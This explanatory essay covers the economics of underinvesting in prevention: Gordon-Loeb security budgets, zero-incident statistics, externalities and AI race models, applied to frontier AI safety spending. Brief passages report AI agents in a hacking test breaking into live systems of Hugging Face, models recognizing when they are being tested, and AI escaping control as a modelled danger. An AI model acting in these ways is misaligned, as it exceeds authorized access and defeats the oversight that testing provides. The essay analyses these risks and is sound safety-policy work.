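# Why organizations underinvest in preventing harms they have not yet suffered, and what that implies for frontier AI safety budgets

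## What it means to spend too little on prevention

A company that stores payment details for several million customers has not had a data breach in ten years. Its board must now set next year's security budget. One director wants to cut the budget because there has been no breach. Another replies that a breach would cost about $100 million. Both points are true, but the board still can't work out from them how much to spend.

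Organizations have to decide how much to spend on preventing fires, explosions, fraud and most other rare, large losses. They spend the money every year, but nobody can point to the benefit, because it is a loss that didn't happen. People often complain that organizations spend little on preventing such a loss until they suffer one, and then spend a great deal. This can be a mistake or a reasonable response to a remote danger. Telling which is important for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because the worst harms those systems might cause have never happened to anyone.

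### The rule for a prevention budget

Prevention spending is money, staff time or computing power that an organization uses to make a harm less likely or less severe before it happens. It reduces expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a numerical example that fits the board's decision if the figures are read as millions of dollars a year. The last column, which is not in Shavell's example, shows the company's own costs if it bore only $40 million of the damage and its customers and their banks bore the rest.

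| Prevention spending | Yearly probability of a breach | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus expected loss | Same total, counting only the company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 9.2 |

If we ignore the last column for now, the best budget is $3 million. The first $3 million removes $5 million of expected loss, so it is worth spending. Another $3 million would make a breach less likely, but it would remove only $2 million of expected loss.

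*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) states the general version. Let *x* be prevention spending, *p(x)* the probability of the harm at that level of spending, and *h* the size of the harm. The aim is to minimize *x* + *p(x)h*, the sum of prevention spending and expected loss. Shavell assumes that each further dollar reduces *p(x)*, but by less than the one before, because the cheap and effective precautions come first. The minimum then lies where −*p′(x)h* = 1, which means that spending should rise until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, the right budget is zero.

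This version of the rule treats a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A company that could go bankrupt from a single breach may reasonably want to pay more than that to avoid one.

### Whose losses count

In the last column of the table, the company bears only $40 million of a $100 million breach, and its cheapest option becomes spending nothing. Spending $3 million on security would lower the probability of a breach by five percentage points, which is worth only $2 million to the company. On these figures, it has no selfish reason to spend the money unless its share of the damage exceeds $60 million. The harm the company doesn't bear is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others.

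An organization underinvests privately when it spends less on prevention than would serve its own interest, and socially when it spends less than would be best once harm to everyone counts. A company that bears $40 million of the harm and spends nothing is not underinvesting privately, but the total cost to everyone is $15 million when it could have been $13 million. In Shavell's more extreme starting case, there is no legal liability, so a party whose activity endangers only other people takes no care, because care would cost it something and bring it no benefit. If the law makes that party pay for all the harm, the budget that minimizes its own costs is also the socially best one.

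Private and social underinvestment need different remedies. Private underinvestment requires some misjudgment, or some conflict inside the organization between the people who set the budget and the people who would suffer the loss. Better information may fix it, but will do little about social underinvestment by a company that already understands the danger and expects others to bear the harm.

A low budget alone is not evidence of either failure. The danger may be small, the available precautions may not work, or a few cheap ones may already have removed most of the risk. A large budget can still be too small if the danger is large, effective precautions are available, and most of the risk remains. A loss doesn't prove that the budget was wrong either. At the best budget in the table, $3 million, the company still has a 65 percent chance of at least one breach over ten years. Showing underinvestment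 requires knowing how far extra spending would have reduced the probability of harm, how large the harm would have been, and who would have borne it.

The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* notes that people who overestimate the chance of an accident may take far too much precaution, so errors about rare events do not always lead to small budgets.

### What ten quiet years show

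The director who wanted to cut the budget was relying on the company's track record, meaning its past losses of a given kind, which can be used to estimate how often such losses occur. The company has had none in ten years. How much should that reassure the board?

If a breach has the same probability *p* every year, independent of other years, the probability of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the three levels of risk in the table, 15, 10 and 8 percent, the chance of ten years without a breach is 20, 35 and 43 percent respectively, so such a run would not be surprising at any of them. It is only about twice as likely at the lowest risk as at the highest, which makes it weak evidence for a decision that depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

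We can also calculate the highest *p* that is still plausible after ten years without harm. By the usual threshold, a value of *p* is implausible if it gives such a record less than a 5 percent chance. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered the side effect in question. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives an upper bound of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 25.9 percent for *n* = 10. So a company that has gone ten years without harm cannot, from that record alone, rule out a yearly risk of one in four.

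*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for this bound to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication: 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. The shortcut is meant for more than 30 cases, and with ten it gives 30 percent, which is too high. Surgeons can accumulate cases quickly, but a company adds only one year at a time and would need about 300 quiet years to bring the bound below 1 percent. Thirty similar companies with ten quiet years each could together supply the same evidence, but only if they really are similar and whatever strikes one is unlikely to strike the others at the same time.

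The rule for prevention spending needs the average probability, given everything the company knows. The 26 percent figure is an upper bound on what the record allows, so it would be a mistake to use it in the budget calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how far apart the two can be. Its example is a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The 3/*n* shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The paper then assumes a prior, a belief held before seeing the data, that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be more than five times worse. With that prior, the corresponding upper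 figure after the 167 clean cases is 0.11 percent, and the best estimate for the next patient is 0.022 percent.

Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem, because the standard ones lead to very different estimates. Winkler and colleagues find that after ten trials with no events, the upper 95 percent point ranges from almost zero to 23.8 percent, depending on which of these priors is used. The prior that gives 23.8 percent treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it implies an average probability of about 8 percent after ten years without a breach. For the company's board, that would mean an expected loss of $8 million, compared with $26 million using the 26 percent bound. With so little data, the board has to base most of its estimate on evidence from outside the company's own history, such as breach rates at similar firms or the results of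 hiring people to attempt a break-in.

The arithmetic also assumes that the danger stays constant, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the yearly probability of a loss starts at 1 in 2,000 and doubles every year. Ten quiet years are then still more likely than not, at 57 percent, and in the eleventh year the chance of a loss is 51 percent, about double the supposed upper bound. (If the company has improved its defenses over the decade, the error goes the other way and the bound is too gloomy.)

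A clean record at one level of spending is evidence about the risk at that level, but the director who wants a cut needs to know what the risk would be if spending were lower. Ten quiet years are what one would expect if the danger was always small, but also if the security team was good at its job, and more quiet years at the same level of spending would not show which is true.

### Safety budgets at frontier AI developers

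A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Its safety budget is what it spends on prevention, which includes several kinds of work. Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend. Testing includes measuring whether a new model has dangerous abilities and deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. Monitoring means watching models in use, often with classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. Security protects the model and the company's systems from theft and intrusion. All of this requires staff and computers, and some of the money goes to outsiders, such as the people Anthropic pays for reporting vulnerabilities through its bug bounty programs.

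Prevention also takes time, which never appears in the accounts as spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. The accounts also don't show what a developer gives up when it moves computing power, or compute, to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer with a fixed stock of compute, so any extra for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful.

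The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety work and what total it is divided by. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a developer might disclose its use of compute, with 64 percent going to capability research, 4 percent to other research, 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, and most of the remainder to customers. If the "other research" counts as safety work, safety receives 4 percent of all compute, or 8 percent with the classifiers. Without the classifiers, it receives about 6 percent of research compute. The boundary between capability research and other research is also unclear. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think no workable classification could track exactly which activities end up improving capabilities.

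Compute is also a poor measure of the whole safety effort. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But the company cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Six percent might be too little or plenty. As with any other low budget, one cannot tell which without some idea of what another percentage point would prevent.

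For the worst harms, that idea is very hard to form. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. Fraud with AI-generated media and the use of AI in cyberattacks are already happening, so researchers can study cases. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, such as AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, the evidence consists of modeling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Developers have already had to make decisions on that basis. In 2025, several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

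Frontier AI lacks a track record of harms for more fundamental reasons than good luck. There are few frontier developers, and they have existed for only a few years, so their pooled history is short. Pooling also works badly because separately developed models may share the same vulnerabilities. The models change so fast that the absence of harm last year is evidence about last year's systems rather than this year's. This is the same problem as in the doubling example, in a milder or possibly harsher form. For the largest harms, a track record could never accumulate, because nobody would be in a position to spend more wisely after the first few.

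Smaller incidents do occur. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Anthropic found that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off during 133 million chats with contractors, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but it revised its published risk assessment for that February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

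That second case also affects the calculation based on quiet years. A year counts as quiet only if someone would have noticed the trouble, and the February assessment did not cover the contractor platforms at all. Incidents like these help in estimating how often safeguards fail. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires a judgment about how often such a failure would lead to disaster, and there are no data on that.

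Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which measures adopted early may turn out useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They also see reasons to expect less spending on prevention than would be best for society, since many of the possible harms would fall on third parties and competition rewards speed. This argument from incentives is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

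### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research address different questions about whether organizations spend too little on prevention. Formal models of budget choice show what an organization or an AI developer should spend if certain assumptions hold, and which assumptions make it sensible to wait for a first loss. Laboratory experiments test whether people actually choose that way. The researcher sets the true probability of a rare loss, and so knows when a participant has made a mistake. However, the stakes in these experiments are small, and few of the participants run a company.

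Field data on breaches and disasters can show whether real organizations change their spending after a loss. They rarely show whether the earlier budget was too low, because nobody knows the true probability of the loss. Accident records and case studies show what managers knew beforehand and why they declined to act on it, but they mostly cover companies where something went wrong. AI developers' own records are the only direct source on what those companies spend on safety. Most evidence on how liability, spending requirements or disclosure affect prevention comes from other industries, whose harms usually have a track record that frontier AI lacks.

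## Models of one organization choosing its prevention budget

To spend until the last dollar prevents just a dollar of expected loss, an organization needs to know how much each additional dollar reduces the probability of harm. Gordon and Loeb (2002), two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, modeled this relationship in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* to work out how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. They noted that their answer could also help with protecting other kinds of assets.

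### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb consider a company that decides once how much to add to the security it already has. Let *v* be the probability of a breach if the company adds nothing, *L* the loss from a breach, and *z* the extra spending. (In the paper, *L* also includes the probability that anyone attacks at all. Here an attack is certain, so *L* is just the loss.) The breach function *S(z, v)* gives the probability of a breach that remains after the company has spent *z*. It starts at *v*, falls with every dollar but by less each time, and in the main example gets as close to zero as one likes without reaching it:

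*S(z, v)* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β

The numbers α and β measure how effective the spending is, with α above 0 and β at least 1. The company wants to minimize *z* + *S(z, v)L*, its spending plus its remaining expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Shavell's condition for the best budget, applied to this breach function:

αβ*vL*/(α*z* + 1)^(β+1) = 1

Solving for *z* gives the budget itself:

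*z** = [(αβ*vL*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

If αβ*vL* is 1 or less, the company should add nothing.

For example, a company with a 5 percent chance next year of a breach that would cost it $100 million has an expected loss of $5 million if it spends nothing extra. If β = 1 and α = 1 per $1 million, the first extra million halves the probability to 2.5 percent and the second lowers it to 1.7 percent. The budget that minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss is √5 − 1 million dollars, or about $1.24 million. It lowers the probability to 2.24 percent and the sum to $3.47 million.

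The best budget can rise or fall as security spending becomes more effective. If spending were a tenth as effective (α = 0.1), the company should spend nothing extra. If it were ten times as effective, the company should spend only about $0.61 million, because that amount would already cut the probability to 0.7 percent.

Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions, *v*^(α*z*+1), describes cases where very exposed information is very expensive to protect. In their example, so many people may know about a company's plan to sell one of its businesses that watching them all would cost too much. In one of their numerical examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it the spending would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile.

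### Is 37 percent a ceiling?

The best-known result of the paper is that, for both families, the best budget is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without extra spending. For the first family, write *x* for α*vL*. The budget as a share of expected loss is then

*z**/(*vL*) = [(β*x*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/*x*

For a given β, the optimal budget is at most [β/(β+1)]^(β+1) of the expected loss. This maximum is 25 percent when β = 1 and 30 percent when β = 2, and it approaches 1/*e* as β grows. The $1.24 million in the example is 24.7 percent of the expected loss, close to the maximum for β = 1.

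The limit is based on the expected loss, not the loss itself, so in the example it is $1.84 million rather than $37 million.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every breach function that meets their general assumptions, and later work showed that it doesn't. The economist Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions by dropping the assumption that each dollar achieves less than the one before. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found others that keep this assumption. In these examples, a large enough sum removes the danger completely or almost completely, and the best budget can reach almost 50 percent of expected loss. If one also drops a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, it can come close to 100 percent. For example, if a measure costs $4.9 million and eliminates an expected loss of $5 million, and each dollar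 does about as much good as any other, the company should pay for the whole measure.

The mathematicians Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge separately showed that the 37 percent limit holds whenever the breach function is log-convex, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). Log-convexity means that an extra dollar never removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A precaution that does little until it is nearly complete and then blocks the danger would violate this condition.

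Nobody knows which shape is typical of real precautions. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found only one piece of empirical support, a Japanese study of viruses spread by email. It favored the second of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions over the first, but tested no others. Willemson therefore called for more data before preferring any particular function.

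A more basic problem for frontier AI is that the model, like Shavell's rule, treats a gamble the same as its average outcome. Gordon and Loeb say this is unrealistic when the loss could be catastrophic, and they exclude such losses from the model, along with the protection of national assets. The 37 percent figure therefore gives an AI developer no ceiling on what to spend to prevent a catastrophe. The model also assumes a single period with one threat, though *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this by letting attacks come in clusters. The original Gordon-Loeb model is more useful for comparing budgets, for instance to see how spending changes when someone else bears part of the loss.

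### Harm to other people and harm too large to pay for

Suppose the breach would do $1 billion of damage, $100 million to the company and $900 million to its customers and others. The total expected loss is $50 million, and the budget that minimizes total cost is √50 − 1, or $6.07 million. A company that considers only its own loss spends $1.24 million, which is too little for society but not for the company itself.

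*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes how the Gordon-Loeb model can include externalities by adding everyone else's losses to the company's own. This extension came out of a project for the US Department of Homeland Security, reported in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015). The researchers interviewed senior executives about their security budgets and found that companies gave externalities little or no consideration, as one would expect if they were looking after their own interests. The US Council of Economic Advisers similarly warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms.

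Liability for all the damage would correct this underinvestment only if the company could pay. Suppose it is liable for the full $1 billion, but its assets and any insurance total $200 million. It cannot pay for damage beyond that, so it acts as if *L* were $200 million and spends √10 − 1, or $2.16 million. Shavell analyzed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A party is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause, and liability then deters it too little.

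| Loss the company takes into account | Extra spending | Remaining probability of a breach | Spending plus expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (its own loss) | $1.24 million | 2.24% | $23.6 million |
| $200 million (all it can pay) | $2.16 million | 1.58% | $18.0 million |
| $1 billion (the whole loss) | $6.07 million | 0.71% | $13.1 million |

Liability removes more than half of the avoidable cost here, even though the company can pay for only a fifth of the harm, because the first dollars spent on prevention reduce the risk most. If the breach could do $10 billion of damage, the best budget for society would rise to $21.4 million, while the company would still spend $2.16 million. Once a harm exceeds a company's total wealth, making it larger gives the company no more reason to prevent it. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI would exceed the wealth of any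 developer, which is one reason liability proposals often include compulsory insurance.

The calculation probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because managers don't want to lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, and that may make them more careful than an owner who thinks only about limited liability. But fear of bankruptcy does not make them care whether the unpaid damage is $800 million or $9.8 billion.

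### When protection depends on someone else

A company may also spend too little because another company it is connected to does. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modeled this in 2003 as "interdependent security". Consider two companies with connected computer networks. Each can pay *c* to rule out a direct breach, which otherwise has probability *p* = 0.1. If the other company is unprotected, a breach spreads from it with probability *q* = 0.3, and the company's own protection doesn't stop it. A breach by either route costs *L* = 100, and a company can suffer that loss only once.

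If the other company has paid for protection, then doing the same saves an expected loss of *pL*, which is 10. If the other company hasn't, protection saves less. In 30 percent of cases the loss would arrive through the neighbor anyway, so the saving is only *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 7. With a cost of 8, a company's expected total costs look like this:

| | The other company protects itself | The other company does not |
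|---|---|---|
| This company protects itself | 8 | 38 |
| This company does not | 10 | 37 |

Each company does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither company would gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both pay for protection and each has costs of 8, and in the other, neither pays and each has expected costs of 37. Both equilibria exist whenever protection costs between 7 and 10. Two companies in the worse equilibrium could leave it by assuring each other that they will invest, and once both had invested, neither would have a reason to stop.

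If protection costs more than 10, assuring each company that the other will pay is no longer enough. At a cost of 20, each would still be better off if both paid, because it would bear a cost of 20 instead of 37. But a company whose neighbor has paid can save 10 by not paying itself, so an agreement would need enforcement. AI race models have a related structure, but in them a developer may also lose the lead by being careful.

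This mechanism works only if the companies are connected in a particular way. If one company's precautions drove attackers toward the other, each might spend too much trying to be the better protected of the two. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out how attackers respond to security spending, a limitation they acknowledge.

### Managers and results that nobody can see

In the models so far, the company acts as one person with one aim. In practice, owners hire managers and have to judge their work by what they can observe, which does not include the losses that prevention avoided.

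Suppose a manager who expects to stay for three years cuts the prevention budget to zero at the company in the earlier example, which should be spending $1.24 million a year to avoid a $100 million breach. Over the three years, the cut saves $3.7 million and adds $8.3 million of expected loss, but only the savings appear in the accounts. The chance of three years without a breach falls only from 93 percent to 86 percent, so the manager will most likely leave with a clean record and better financial results, and the owners will have almost no way of noticing the mistake.

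Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 theory of employees with several tasks explains why a bonus can make this worse. When tasks compete for an employee's time and attention, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them, paying more for those results draws effort away from the other tasks. If a product manager's bonus depends on revenue and launch dates, every week spent looking for security flaws costs the manager money, and a larger bonus increases that loss even if the owners want both kinds of work done.

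The theory suggests weakening the bonus for the measured task, even to the point of a flat salary, or giving the unmeasured task to someone else, which here could mean a security chief with a separate budget. A separate team only works if it has enough authority to get its measures adopted. A security chief who takes the blame for every breach but gets no credit for a successful product may also demand too much prevention.

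This is private underinvestment because the owners lose by it. Gordon and Loeb mention conflicts between senior management and the security chief but do not model them. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, chief financial officers were less optimistic than the heads of technology and security about whether anyone could anticipate breaches and estimate their costs. All the firms had trouble estimating future losses in dollars. The survey doesn't show that bonuses caused any company to cut prevention.

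### Why a careful company may spend less after quiet years

A company that cuts its budget after a long quiet period may just be learning from experience. Suppose it is unsure about *v* and describes its beliefs with a Beta(1, 19) distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. This is equivalent to having seen one breach in 20 earlier years. The distribution's mean is 1/20, or 5 percent, and falls to 1/(20 + *n*) after *n* quiet years. In the Gordon-Loeb example, only the mean affects the budget because expected loss is proportional to *v*.

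After 20 quiet years the estimate is 2.5 percent and the best budget is √2.5 − 1, or $0.58 million, less than half of what it was, even though nobody has become complacent. If a breach occurs the next year, the estimate rises to 2/41, or 4.9 percent, and the best budget roughly doubles to $1.21 million. So a sharp increase in spending after a loss does not prove that the earlier budget was a mistake, because a company that had made no mistake would also increase its spending.

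How far the budget should fall depends on three things. The first is what the company spent during the quiet years. The 2.5 percent estimate assumes it had no extra protection in those years. If it was spending $1.24 million a year, quiet years were more likely whatever the underlying danger, so they are weaker evidence that the danger is low. The estimate of *v* then falls only to about 3.5 percent, and the best budget only to $0.87 million.

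The size of the cut also depends on how much evidence lay behind the original estimate. A company that also started at 5 percent, but with ten times as much evidence, would hold a Beta(10, 190) belief. The same 20 quiet years would lower its estimate to 4.5 percent and its budget only slightly, to $1.13 million.

The same fall in the estimate cuts the best budget by a smaller share when the possible harm is larger. If the whole $1 billion counts, a fall from 5 to 2.5 percent lowers the best budget from $6.07 million to $4 million, a cut of about a third, compared with more than half when only $100 million counts.

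The case for any such cut is weaker if the danger changes quickly, as it may for a frontier AI developer.

### When it makes sense to wait for an attack

Past attacks can also show where to spend. In Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's "iterated weakest link" model, a defender has to choose which of many possible threats to protect against. The defender is unsure which weakness would be cheapest to exploit, but the attacker knows and strikes there if it is profitable. When there is only one round, a somewhat uncertain defender protects against more threats as a precaution. With repeated rounds, it can be better to protect against fewer at first, let the attacker reveal the weakest point, and then repair it.

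Repairing weak points only after they are attacked can cost less than fixing them all in advance. For example, a company might have ten possible weak points, each of which costs $1 million to fix. Attackers would find two of them worth exploiting, but the company doesn't know which two. Fixing all ten in advance costs $10 million. Waiting costs two breaches plus $2 million for repairs, so it is cheaper if a breach costs less than $4 million. Waiting saves $6 million if each breach costs $1 million, but it costs an extra $192 million if each breach costs $100 million. Waiting is also a poor choice if the company can't find out how the attackers got in, because it then pays for the breach and still has ten possible weak points. If repairs cost more after an attack than before it, the $4 million threshold falls.

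*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) offers a more general defense of reacting. It models a computer system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender has a fixed budget, and spending money on a step makes it more costly for the attacker to use. In each round, the defender divides the budget among the steps, and the attacker sees the allocation before choosing a route. The defender then learns the route and moves money toward the steps on it, giving more to those that are easier to defend.

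They compare this reactive defender with one that knows every weakness in advance but must commit to a single allocation. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds its average profit against the best fixed defense by at most an amount that shrinks toward zero. The reactive defender can do better than the fixed one because it wastes nothing on attacks that never come. If only one of ten identical-looking targets is valuable, a defender who spreads the budget evenly in advance lets the attacker earn ten times the return on an attack that a well-informed defender would allow. A reactive defender soon learns which target is valuable.

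Barth and colleagues state two main conditions, that no single attack can be catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget around without much penalty. The defender must also observe the attacks. Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the latest attack and recommend considering all past attacks, with less weight on older ones.

The guarantee is also slow to take effect. The paper gives a formula for the largest possible gap between the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender and against the best fixed defense. With 100 possible steps, all equally hard to defend, this limit is more than the defender's entire budget after ten attacks, about 21 percent of it after 100, and about 5 percent after 1,000. The defender may learn faster than that. But the reactive defender in the model does not protect a step until an attacker has used it, so the first attack meets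 no defense.

The theorem compares two defenders with the same budget and concerns only how they divide it, so it does not support spending little until something happens. It does give a reason to keep money and staff available for problems that have not yet appeared. It also measures the attacker's profit, which can be small when the harm to everyone else is large.

The conditions hold for some of the harms that concern an AI developer. People constantly try to use chatbots for fraud, most attempts do limited damage, and the company can study them and shift its efforts accordingly. A company could also learn from a case in which its chatbot helped someone kill thousands of people, but it could not accept those deaths as a way of learning. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that a reactive approach is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no "next round" in which to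 use what it has learned.

Waiting for one's own loss also makes less sense when a company can learn about the threat in less harmful ways. Gordon and colleagues treat delay as an option that a company keeps while it is unsure about the threat, and argue that sharing information between firms would probably lead them to invest earlier. A company that hears in detail how attackers broke into a competitor learns much of what it was waiting to find out, without being breached itself. For harms that would be intolerable even once, that information would have to come from tests, smaller failures and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but, partly by luck, did not).

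## Models of AI developers choosing between capability and safety

The models of a single organization fit a frontier AI developer less well than they fit a company that stores customer data. A developer could cause more harm than it could pay for, and a catastrophe might leave it no chance to use what it learned. The danger also probably grows as AI models become more capable.

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1 percent in the first year and doubles every year, reaching 8 percent in the fourth. The chance of getting through the first three years without a disaster is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or 93 percent. If the risk had stayed at 1 percent, that chance would have been 97 percent. Because the two figures are so close, three years without a disaster provide little evidence about whether the risk is small and steady or doubling every year.

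A company that learns from such a record may move its budget in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, a company that starts with a risk estimate of 5 percent and assumes the risk is constant lowers its estimate to 4.3 percent after three quiet years. It then cuts its budget from $1.24 million to $1.09 million, when it should be spending $1.83 million because the true risk is 8 percent.

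Nobody has measured how fast the danger from AI grows, and good safety research could slow or reverse it. Gan assumes that the danger rises with capability because a more capable model is better able to escape control. Tests could in principle make up for the lack of measurements, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often recognize when they are being tested.

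### A race in which care costs speed

Competition may give a developer another reason to spend less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

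A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, but when it is small, a team that would otherwise lose can win by taking slightly less care.

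Consider the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n* and now runs an extra risk ε of disaster in that case. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

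*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if this is more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team has the same one in two chance of winning as if both had been fully careful, so neither gains anything by taking the risk.

### More rivals

With five teams instead of two, safety in this example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. The table shows the probability of disaster in a race where skill matters more (μ = 2), calculated with the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

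| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams never makes these races more dangerous. Adding teams does, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, at μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

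*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race riskier. In the model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

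When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. For example, suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of going well and earning the winner 10, and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 30. The winner's expected payoff is −10 and every other firm's is −15, so all the firms would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm does better by winning the race than by staying out.

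*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 analysis of the race to AGI, concludes that a catastrophe shared by all players does not affect a firm's decision to race, however large the catastrophe is. This holds only if the firm's own choice does not change the probability of the catastrophe. In an example where joining the race gives the firm an even chance of winning and the loss from a catastrophe is 30, joining stops being worthwhile if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than about seven percentage points. If the loss is 300, the threshold falls to less than one point. A leading developer whose decisions change the pace of the whole industry therefore has a stronger selfish reason to hold back than a small developer with almost no effect on it.

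Having fewer firms would not automatically make AI development safer in every respect. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety, but they increase the risk once the number of firms passes the critical point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, risk imposed on others and the contest to be first. A merger could end the contest but would not make the remaining firm more patient.

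### When competitors hold back

In the race models so far, firms choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The wider this gap, the higher the risk can become.

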